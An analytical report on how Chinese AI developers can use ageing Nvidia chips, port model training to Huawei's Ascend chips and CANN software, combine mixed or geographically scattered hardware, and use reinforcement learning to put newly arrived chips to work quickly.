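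A chip is still useful after its last frontier run. When Epoch AI counted all notable models instead of only the ten largest, it found one recent design still in use 6.5 years after release. Old cards also hold their price. Liang called Nvidia's cards hard currency and said High-Flyer had sold its retired ones for good money. A company that can't buy newer chips will keep training on old ones for longer than an American competitor would, but its runs will be smaller relative to the largest runs at the time.

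An H200 that starts work in January 2027 has about nine months of frontier use left based on the median frontier lifespan, or 16 months based on the longest so far. DeepSeek needed at least 14 months to get from its H800s to V3. A buyer who took that long to produce a model, starting in January 2027, would finish about five months after the median lifespan ended.

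## Training on Huawei Ascend: moving from CUDA to CANN

A Chinese developer whose Nvidia chips are ageing can turn to Huawei's Ascend series, the main domestic alternative. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, most of them 910Cs. A 910C does about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, three-quarters of an H100's speed, and the older 910B does 376 trillion. Yet *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. It attributes this first to the short supply of domestic chips and second to their weak software; a buyer who already has the chips faces only the software problem.

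### The layers between a program and the chip

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source programming framework. A PyTorch program is a list of operators, such as "multiply these two matrices" or "add these two lists", and other software translates each one into instructions for the particular chip.

For every operator, PyTorch looks up a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. The chip's maker supplies a library of kernels for the common operators. A compiler can merge several operators into a single kernel, so intermediate results don't have to be written to slow memory and read back. A communication library moves data between chips, and debugging tools help engineers find out why a job crashed or slowed down.

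| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to PyTorch | built in | torch_npu, an add-on |
| Ready-made kernels | CUDA libraries such as cuDNN | CANN's operator library |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Merging of operators | compilers that build new kernels while the program runs | a graph compiler with narrower coverage |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
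| Debugging and timing | Nsight | MindStudio |

Huawei has a counterpart for every layer of Nvidia's software stack, but it introduced CANN in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman write that developers often complain of poor documentation, and that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFLYTEK to help port their training code and keep it running.

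*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), a detailed account from outside Huawei, describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one to grade other models' answers and one to interpret images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Getting both to work took twelve patches to the Ascend version of a standard serving program. Under sustained load, low-level chip faults sometimes killed the process, so Yu had to set up automatic restarts. He also turned off several speed optimizations because they gave wrong results or crashed.

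This was inference (running a finished model), not training, and the chips were older than Huawei's current generation. Most of the bugs appeared in unusual combinations of features. For example, when Yu split the image model into two pipeline stages, the software merged several parallel streams of data at the boundary and copied the result back into each. This made the streams identical, and the model's output got worse without any error message. Nobody had noticed the bug because the software's developers tested a text-only setup with a single stage.

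### Porting one operator

Attention is the operator that determines how much each token in a language model draws on the earlier ones. It scores every pair of tokens, discards the scores of pairs that aren't allowed, turns the remaining scores into weights, and uses these to mix information from the tokens. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

On Nvidia chips, most developers use FlashAttention, a kernel that processes attention scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. The CUDA version can't run on Ascend chips, whose cores are organised differently, with one unit for multiplying matrices, another for most other arithmetic, and a separate engine for moving data between memories. A good attention kernel has to keep all three busy at once.

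Huawei wrote such a kernel, NPU Fusion Attention, and used it to train the model described in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). Part of the work was handling the mask, the table of token pairs to blank out. Huawei packed several documents into each training sequence, and tokens in one document must not draw on another, so the mask differed for each sequence. For a sequence of 128,000 tokens, a full mask has about 17 billion entries, which at one byte each would fill more than a quarter of the 64 gigabytes of memory on each chip. Huawei's kernel instead reuses a 2,048 by 2,048 template and takes a list of where each document ends.

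A developer with a standard model can call this kernel in place of FlashAttention, but also has to change the code that prepares the masks. If no suitable kernel exists, the developer can change the model. *PanguMotion* (2026), a project on predicting how traffic will move, had two attention operators that needed a GPU and replaced both with a plain version that runs on Ascend.

The remaining option is to write a new kernel, which laboratories with unusual model designs have to do most often. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's design would have broken down into hundreds of small operators, so the engineers wrote merged kernels to replace most of them. When porting, engineers have to test each kernel by giving both chips the same input and comparing the results. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, and these need the same checks. Engineers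 then run tests on many chips at once, which is when faults like Yu's appear. A training run with such a fault may continue but produce a worse model.

### The R2 attempt

DeepSeek's first experience with Ascend went well. According to Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, a book about the chips by Fang Xingdong says Huawei and DeepSeek put V3 and R1 into service on more than 3,000 of them over a few days of the 2025 Lunar New Year holiday.

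Training was much harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after it released R1 in January. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes passages from the report, according to which DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" while training its next model, R2, and went back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping Huawei's for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team never completed a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek missed its planned May launch.

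Two months earlier, The Information had given a different explanation. According to TechNode's (2025) summary, it reported that H20s were scarce after the US restrictions and that Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with R2's performance. Both accounts may be right, since a shortage of H20s would have been a good reason to try Ascend. Patel and colleagues also attribute the delay of DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. All of these claims come from people outside the company or from anonymous sources.

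If the Financial Times is right, the attempt lasted less than seven months, the time between R1's release and the report. It ended with the port unfinished, even though DeepSeek's engineers had written kernels below the level of CUDA for V3 and were probably among the best qualified in China for this work.

Serving a model is easier than training it because the chips run only the forward pass and usually work in small groups, so a fault stops one group rather than the whole cluster.

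### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's own teams have completed large runs, including Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. In a pipeline, some chips sit idle until the first data reaches them, and finer scheduling cut that idle share from 30% to 7%. With that change in place, utilisation was about 43%. Merged kernels and other changes raised it to 52%, at the upper end of what large runs on Nvidia chips achieve.

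The training compute was about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 29% of Llama 3.1 405B's by Huawei's comparison. If the chips were 910Bs, the run would have taken about 77 days at the final utilisation.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train because the chips exchange more data. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei trained one with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation. An earlier version of the system reached 18.9% on about 4,000 chips.

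To choose a model shape that suited the chip, the team built a simulator and compared around 10,000 designs without training them. For the final model, the simulator predicted that one forward and backward pass would take 15.5 seconds, and it took 17.2 on the real cluster. The 910B is fast at arithmetic relative to its memory and link bandwidth, so the team chose relatively wide layers, which give each chip more arithmetic for every byte it moves.

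This second cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take 117 days, compared with 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. The two clusters have similar total peak speeds, assuming Huawei's chips were 910Bs. Part of the difference in training time may come from Huawei's model, which is slightly larger than V3 and may need more arithmetic per token.

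| Model | Chips | Training done on Chinese chips | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5, January 2024 | domestic, number not given | all | press reports about iFLYTEK |
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | all | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend | all | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | Ascend, number not given | part | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | about 1,000 Ascend 910C | a later round of post-training | Shenzhen's government and a team including Huawei |

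Huawei makes the chips, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It can also assign its own chip designers to fix a failing kernel, which an ordinary customer can't count on. But the papers describe their methods in enough detail for other engineers to check much of the work, and a company trying to impress buyers wouldn't invent a utilisation of 30% after months of tuning.

Other developers also say they have trained models on Chinese chips. Zhipu, a Beijing company, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image model GLM-Image on Ascend chips from start to finish. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its language model LongCat-2.0 on domestic chips. But in November 2026 Cailian Press still treated it as an open question whether a top Chinese model could complete pre-training on domestic hardware.

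No Ascend training run with a published size comes close to the frontier. To match 100,000 H200s at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 175,000 910Cs at Pangu Ultra MoE's 30% utilisation, or about 101,000 at Pangu Ultra's 52%.

### What is known about DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Within hours, Reuters' Eduardo Baptista reported, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems fully supported the model and that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training. Flash is the smaller version, with 284 billion parameters compared with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek didn't say which chips it had used to train either version, and Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown.

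"Part of the training" could mean weeks of pre-training or a short stage at the end. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 on advanced Nvidia chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. That doesn't contradict Huawei's statement, because DeepSeek could have used both. DeepSeek's technical report mentions that the company used both Nvidia and Ascend chips to test a new method for communication between experts, but at the time DeepSeek released only the CUDA code.

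The post-training of V4-Pro on 910Cs was a separate project, which James (2026) reported in June in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The project further trained all the parameters of DeepSeek's finished model on a cluster of about 1,000 chips. Cailian Press points out that it involved no pre-training.

The evidence for serving is much better. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the inference code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* gives DeepSeek's measurements from live traffic. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, half of requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, but other companies with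 the same chips can now run the code themselves.

### CANN and the Ascend 950 in late 2026

Huawei said in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. It has also opened the Ascend C interfaces and the chip's lower-level instructions to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that run on chips from several makers.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the libraries it had published for Nvidia chips. The two main ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, are DeepGEMM-Ascend, which multiplies matrices, and DeepEP-Ascend, which moves tokens between experts during training and inference. DeepGEMM-Ascend uses the same programming interface as its Nvidia counterpart, so developers can keep most of the code that calls it.

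Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that DeepGEMM-Ascend reaches 99.8% of the chip's theoretical speed under certain conditions. That figure is for one operator on one chip. Utilisation in a whole training job is much lower, between 30% and 52% in Huawei's own runs. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* notes that the libraries need the Ascend 950 and that DeepSeek measured their speed on a trial hardware kit that isn't on general sale. A company with 910Bs or 910Cs can't simply install them.

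The 950 comes in two versions, and Huawei aims the 950DT at training. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, and its links carry 2 terabytes a second, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the chip's speed as 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half that of an H200. A buyer would therefore need roughly 190,000 of the Huawei chips to match 100,000 H200s in 8-bit training at the same utilisation.

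The same article, from an Italian technology site, compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at processing prompts, which, like training, depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The Ascend chip processed 26,030 tokens a second and the Blackwell chip 77,740. Generating text depends more on memory and the links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers raised the Ascend chip's speed at this task from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800 by improving the software and spreading the model over more chips, so a first port can evidently leave more than half of a chip's useful speed unused.

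The next test is pre-training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to use the 950 as the main hardware for its next model, and Cailian Press heard the same from several people in the industry. *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (Exame, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek hopes to start training on the 950DT by the end of 2026. If the plan holds, DeepSeek's first full pre-training run on Ascend will come roughly two years after its first attempt to train there, with some of that time spent waiting for a better chip.

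### What porting adds to an inflow

A team that already uses CUDA can start its first jobs on Nvidia chips as soon as the cluster works, as xAI did at Colossus, and retune its code during training.

A team new to Ascend has to finish most of the port before a large run makes sense. Suppose a developer receives enough chips for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. With Nvidia chips and a month of tests, pre-training ends after four months. With Ascend chips of the same total peak speed, a nine-month port and 30% utilisation, pre-training ends after 13 months. The nine months are a guess, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that a laboratory with its own model design would be optimistic to expect a shorter port. A company that trains a standard model with Huawei's published methods could need much less time.

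Most of this delay can overlap with the wait for chips. A developer who gets a few hundred sample chips nine months early can do most of the porting before the main delivery, and lose little more than the extra month of computing. A second model on the same chips needs far less porting than the first.

When many companies receive Ascend chips at once, they will compete for help from Huawei's engineers, and lower-priority companies may wait longer for that help than for the chips. Open-source code should ease this problem by letting customers fix more faults themselves.

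### Going back to Nvidia

A laboratory that has moved to CANN may later receive Nvidia chips again, as Chinese buyers hoped to in 2026. The only reported case of a return to Nvidia is DeepSeek's after its R2 attempt, but DeepSeek had never stopped using Nvidia chips, so its CUDA code still worked. It also kept preparing for Ascend. In August 2025, a week after the report about R2, it released V3.1 and described the model's number format as designed for the next generation of domestic chips, according to Fortune (2025).

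Moving back to CUDA should be much easier than moving to CANN. Nvidia has a kernel for nearly every common operator, and most open-source AI code runs on CUDA first, so a laboratory can often replace its Ascend kernels with standard ones. Either chip can load the trained model's weights. A laboratory that has kept its CUDA version up to date could probably start training within weeks, though nobody seems to have published a measurement. A team that had not maintained its CUDA code for two years would have to update it for new chips and new versions of PyTorch.

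DeepSeek's recent tools reduce the work of maintaining both CUDA and CANN versions of the code. A kernel written in TileLang can run on either Nvidia or Ascend chips, and the two DeepGEMM libraries have matching interfaces, so engineers can swap one for the other without changing the program that calls them. They still have to test and tune everything on both chips. Using both in a single training job is harder still.

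The model's design may need more work than the code. A model designed for the 910B, like Pangu Ultra MoE, will run correctly on an H200, but a different design might train faster there. Choosing that design requires new trial runs, which take weeks.

A lab in the middle of a long Ascend run would probably not move it to Nvidia chips, because switching would take weeks of testing and could introduce an error that nobody notices. If Nvidia chips reached DeepSeek while V5 was training on the 950, DeepSeek would more likely use them first for trial runs or post-training, and the first model pre-trained on them would be the one after V5.

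## Training across mixed and scattered chips

A Chinese laboratory would probably add new H200s to a mixed fleet of accelerators from different makers or generations, including the A800s, H800s and H20s it bought earlier and perhaps a few thousand Ascends. The chips may also be spread across several cities. The computing power available to a single training job is much less than the chips' combined rated speed.

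### Why an even split wastes the faster chips

Each training step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, *Multi-Datacenter Training*, 2024).

Take one H200 and one Ascend 910C working on the same step. The H200 does about 396 trillion operations a second at 40% utilisation, and the 910C about 226 trillion at 30%. If the step needs 6,210 trillion operations, the H200 alone would take 15.7 seconds. The two chips together take less time, but how much less depends on how engineers divide the work:

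| Division of the work | H200's share | H200 finishes after | 910C finishes after | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 50% | 7.8 s | 13.8 s | 13.8 s |
| By rated speed | 57% | 8.9 s | 11.9 s | 11.9 s |
| By measured speed | 64% | 10.0 s | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |

With the even split, the H200 sits idle for six of every 14 seconds, and adding the second chip shortens the step by only 12%. A 910B has half the speed of a 910C, so an even split with it would take 27.5 seconds, much longer than the H200 would take alone. With equal numbers of two chips, an even split helps only if the slower chip runs at more than half the speed of the faster one.

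H800s and H200s have the same peak speed, so a laboratory can split the computation evenly between them, although the H800's links to other chips are slower. An A800 has less than a third of that peak speed, so it needs a smaller share of the work.

### Rated speed and memory

The middle row of the table shows the loss from relying on the chips' specifications. Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemX*, found this problem with two makers' chips, labelled X and Y. X has a rated speed of about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 32 gigabytes of memory, and Y has about 256 trillion and 64 gigabytes. The paper gives the same figures for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B, so these are probably the two chips. By rated speed, X should be 1.17 times as fast as Y, but it did about 1.9 times as much work in training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to differences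 in kernels and in the maturity of the software.

At that ratio, X should handle 21 of the model's 32 layers and Y the other 11. But 21 layers didn't fit into X's memory, and the job crashed. Splitting the layers according to memory gave 8 to X and 24 to Y. The job then ran, but X spent 59% of its time waiting for Y.

Meng and colleagues calculate that the pair delivered only 35% of its combined speed, 55 trillion operations a second out of 156 trillion. That is probably too low. If Y does three-quarters of the work at its own speed of 86 trillion, the pair should reach about 115 trillion, or 57 trillion per chip, so the 55 trillion looks like an average per chip. In that case the pair would have lost about 30% of its combined speed, not 65%.

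The 1.9 figure may also be unreliable. In the same comparison, X reached 70 trillion operations a second on its own and Y reached 86 trillion. That would make Y the faster chip, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.9. Either way, the rated speeds were a poor guide, so a developer has to time its own model on each kind of chip before dividing the work.

Memory is a particular problem for Chinese fleets because the export rules limited chips' speed much more than their memory. By Meng and colleagues' figures, an H100 does 12.4 trillion operations a second for each gigabyte of memory, and an H20 does 1.5 trillion. An H20 can store more of a model than an H100 but takes almost seven times as long to do the same computation.

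### Uneven stages and uneven batches

The older remedy is to make the pipeline stages unequal, so that faster chips hold more of the model's layers. This works well when memory increases roughly in proportion to speed, as it does from the V100 to its successor, the A100. Otherwise, engineers can have the chips with little memory discard some intermediate results and recompute them later. MemX chooses this setting separately for each stage. It tests configurations on a model of the cluster's behaviour and can compare 31,240 of them in 26.5 seconds, but someone must first take measurements on every new type of chip.

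Dividing a model by whole layers also allows only coarse adjustments to each stage's work. In their paper on *ETH*, a system developed mainly at the University of Macau, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model with five layers in each stage, where moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. On a mix of Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 chips, they found that existing methods for dividing layers performed worse as models grew. With 175 billion parameters, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32% of the computing power was idle.

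ETH instead varies the amount of text each pipeline processes. It builds several pipelines, each with its own layout, and gives the faster ones a larger share of every batch. Each pipeline processes its text in small portions, so giving it more text adds portions but uses hardly any more memory. The shares can also be adjusted in very small steps, since a batch contains many pieces of text. DeepSeek-V3's batch had at least 251 times as many pieces as the model had layers.

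Exchanging gradients is more complicated when pipelines have different layouts, because they cut the same layer into different pieces. ETH has to rearrange these into matching blocks before adding them up. Even so, it trained between 1.2 and 2 times as fast as two earlier systems for mixed chips. Yu and colleagues don't report its speed against a uniform cluster with the same total power, so the tests don't show how much speed is still lost by mixing chips.

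### Chips from different makers

ETH's Ascend variants all use Huawei's software. Combining chips from different makers is a further problem because Nvidia's communication library connects only Nvidia chips and Huawei's connects only Ascends. Gloo, a general-purpose library, can connect both, but it passes data through the main memory of both servers when sending it across the network from one chip to another.

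*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that avoids these detours. The server's processor controls the transfer, while the network card reads data straight from the chip's memory. To add up gradients, each maker's chips first compute a subtotal with that maker's library. The groups then exchange subtotals, and each adds the one it receives to its own, using the same library. Nobody therefore has to write new low-level code for each maker's chip.

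The team tried it on Nvidia A800s and on chips from three unnamed makers. Gathering data across makers reached 86% to 98% of the speed of the slower maker's own library, but adding up gradients reached at most 71%. In training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, two servers of different makes took 7.6% longer per step than two A800 servers. Going from two A800 servers to a mixed group of four raised the speed by 56%, and going from four to eight raised it by at most another 51%. Four times as many servers therefore gave at most about 2.4 times the speed.

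Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) got the best result, in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, by joining a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight MI325X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. They split each model into two pipeline stages, one for each maker's chips, so that the AMD and Nvidia chips exchanged only the simple one-to-one messages sent between stages. The AMD chips held 15 of Llama-8B's 32 layers and 12 of Qwen2-7B's 28. The mixed cluster reached 98.2% of the all-Nvidia speed on Llama and 94.4% on Qwen.

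Those percentages are presumably speeds per chip, since the mixed cluster had 16 chips and the Nvidia baseline had eight. They make the method look slightly better than it is, because the AMD server was only about 3% slower than the Nvidia one on Llama and 8% slower on Qwen. A perfect combination would have reached about 99% and 96% of the baseline, so mixing reduced speed by less than two percentage points. The training job frequently hung, and the paper describes the debugging as extensive.

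### How far the tests are from a frontier run

*Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of Nvidia chips together, a mix that resembles what many Chinese companies own. Nvidia's own library supports this. The system combines unequal stages with unequal batches and moves the parts of the model it isn't using into the server's main memory. On four H100s and 16 A100s, it reached 63% of peak speed with a 65-billion-parameter model. On 128 older, slower chips in two regions, it reached 15% to 39%. This measure usually includes the repeated calculations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% to 50% typical of large runs.

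| System | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 billion | 94% and 98% of all-Nvidia speed |
| HetCCL | up to 8 servers, half of them A800s | 3 and 8 billion | 8% more time per step than all-Nvidia, with two servers |
| Zorse | 20 to 128 Nvidia chips of several generations | 7 to 65 billion | 15% to 63% of peak speed |
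| MemX | 20 chips from three makers | 7 to 70 billion | chose the fastest layout of those measured |
| ETH | up to 1,024 Ascend 910Bs, two variants at a time | 0.35 to 175 billion | 1.2 to 2 times as fast as other mixed-chip systems |

The largest of these tests mixed 512 910B2s with 512 910B3s, which together have the same rated speed as about 360 H200s. That is less than half a percent of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster. The tests were also short. Hu and colleagues ran 500 steps, and Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 to check that the model learned normally, compared with more than a million for Llama 3. Short runs can't show what happens when chips fail every hour, and HetCCL adds no failure handling of its own.

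Some large developers have come closer to mixing chips. The first Colossus combined H100s with H200s, but these are about the easiest chips to mix, because Nvidia makes both and they have the same peak speed. Huawei's claimed role in training DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not necessarily mean that its chips and Nvidia's worked on the same job.

### One job for each kind of chip

A laboratory can avoid most of this trouble by giving each kind of chip its own work. According to the Financial Times report on R2, DeepSeek did this when it returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. A user's request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can send one request to an Nvidia server and the next to an Ascend server without the two servers exchanging data.

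Separate jobs needn't be slower. Suppose a company has 100,000 H200s, of which 20,000 serve its users, and also owns 20,000 910Cs. It wants to do the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that would take 90 days on all the H200s:

- If the 910Cs stay idle, the 80,000 remaining H200s need about 112 days.
- If the 910Cs join the training run and the mixed job loses nothing, the run takes about 98 days.
- If the 910Cs serve users instead, they can replace about 11,400 H200s, and the run again takes about 98 days.

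The last figure assumes that the 910C is as far behind the H200 in serving as in training. The gap may be smaller, because serving depends more on memory. The company would still have to port its model to CANN, but only for inference, and DeepSeek has published code that does this for its own model on the newest Ascend chips.

The argument doesn't hold when the company has few users, because it then has no serving work to give the slower chips. Those chips can either help with training or run smaller jobs. Trial runs are the obvious choice, since each needs only a small part of the fleet. In reinforcement learning, slower chips can also generate the model's attempts at tasks.

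A company can even split the work of answering a single question, using a chip with fast arithmetic to read the prompt and one with plenty of memory to write the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2-7B, giving one task to A800s and the other to another maker's chips. Compared with two A800s, the mixed pair took up to 30% longer to produce the first word, and its throughput was a third lower. They attribute this to the slower chip, not the connection. A company with many H20s, which are slow but have plenty of memory, could sensibly use them to write answers.

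### Chips at several sites

The new chips may also be too many for one site. A buyer might have power for 50,000 H200s in one city and 50,000 in another, but data parallelism requires the two halves to exchange gradients after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, each exchange sends 1.6 terabytes in each direction. With a step every six seconds, the connection would need to carry more than two terabits a second, hundreds of times the capacity of a good internet line. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take 5,000 years to train this way over ordinary internet connections.

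Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for a few hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends this difference to the other sites.
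4. The sites average the differences, update the shared model with the result, and begin the next round from there.

If the sites exchange data every 500 steps, the same 405-billion-parameter model needs about 4.3 gigabits a second on average. Compressing the differences reduces this further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, so exchanging less often cuts traffic but may produce a worse model.

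Google DeepMind (2026) used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At those speeds, each full exchange would take from about one and a quarter to just over three minutes without compression. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is designed to let the other sites continue when one fails. Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks. Its charts of how well the method copes with failures are based partly on simulated runs.

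### The largest models trained this way

Most of the larger examples come from groups that train over the public internet, often on chips owned by volunteers or strangers. *INTELLECT-1* had 10 billion parameters, and Psyche's Consilience had 40 billion. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion. Its scores approached those of conventionally trained models of similar size, although according to the paper the comparison isn't fully controlled. If the model was trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 was, its training took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The 90-day run on 100,000 H200s would use about 700 times as much.

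Some developers claim to have trained larger models, but their claims seem to concern the method's speed more than a finished model. 0G, a company with a rival system, says its DiLoCoX framework scaled to 107 billion parameters in 2025. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from a site that promotes the network behind the project, reports a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a single site. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token if the model uses all its parameters for every token. Forty-eight A100s at 40% utilisation would then take more than three years to train on a trillion tokens, so Orion-100B is probably a demonstration. Covenant-72B is therefore the largest of these models that anyone appears to have trained in full.

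In DiLoCo every participant holds the whole model, which makes taking part expensive. *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos' account of its own work, reports that each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about $50 an hour. Orion-100B instead splits the model between participants, as does *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research. *Agora* describes 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, training a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The machines had different chips and came and went during the run, so the method can handle hardware that is both mixed and scattered, though the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the same rule of thumb.

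### How large developers connect campuses

A developer that owns its data centres can take the simpler route of buying a bigger connection. Two terabits a second is far too much for the public internet, but a single pair of modern optical fibres can easily carry it. With dedicated fibre, two campuses can train synchronously, exchanging gradients at every training step as they would inside one building.

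An early example is Gemini 1 Ultra, which Google trained across several data centres, according to Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros. They also describe Google campuses around Council Bluffs, Iowa, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. Light in a fibre covers 50 miles and back in less than a millisecond. A round trip between the American coasts takes 43 milliseconds, before counting network equipment, and the analysts thought in 2024 that this delay would be hard to overcome for synchronous training. One coast-to-coast round trip would take under 1% of a six-second training step, but a real exchange takes several rounds of messages, and every chip waits for the slowest message.

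They expected that as clusters grew, developers would move back towards methods in which sites don't wait for each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt pre-training run spread over several sites. It treats pure pre-training as the hardest test because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easier to divide between sites.

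A buyer with a sudden inflow of chips could save months by splitting the run between two sites. The 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 180 days on the 50,000 H200s at one site, but 100 days on both sites together, even if the connection between them slowed training by 10%. A buyer that waited for a single hall big enough for all the chips could not start the run for about two years, if the hall were built at the pace of Huawei's Horinger campus.

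## Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning as a faster use of new chips

Pre-training across two cities needs a very high-bandwidth connection because the sites exchange gradients at every step. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, requires the sites to exchange much less data. It also starts from a finished base model, so a developer with new chips can skip about three months of pre-training. DeepSeek made R1 this way on 512 chips and released it in January 2025. xAI says it used its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster for the RL of Grok 4, which came out that July.

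### One round of an RL run

An RL run repeats the same round many times:

1. Chips called generators load the current model and write several answers to each problem, often 16.
2. A checker scores every answer. In DeepSeek's maths and code problems a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. These subjects suit RL because a program can verify the answer.
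3. A second group of chips, the trainers, adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) so that good answers become more likely.
4. The trainers send the new weights to the generators.

DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

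Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used about 4.5 times as much compute to generate them as to update the weights, and they expect generation's share to grow as models reason at greater length.

### Why new chips can start early

A generator writes answers without exchanging anything with the other generators. If its server fails, the run loses those answers but the other generators keep working, whereas in ordinary pre-training one failure stops the whole job. Technicians can also add servers one at a time, and each can start work once it passes its own tests, even if the network for the full cluster is unfinished. A slow chip writes fewer answers but doesn't delay faster ones. Only the trainers, which are in the minority, have to work in step.

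The generators don't need the very latest weights either. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of coordinating generators and trainers. In the first, the generators finish a whole batch of answers before the trainers use it. In the second, called PipelineRL, the generators run continuously and switch to new weights as soon as they arrive, even in the middle of an answer. PipelineRL reached about the same quality with less compute because fewer chips sat idle. It worked best when the trainers could get up to eight steps ahead of the generators.

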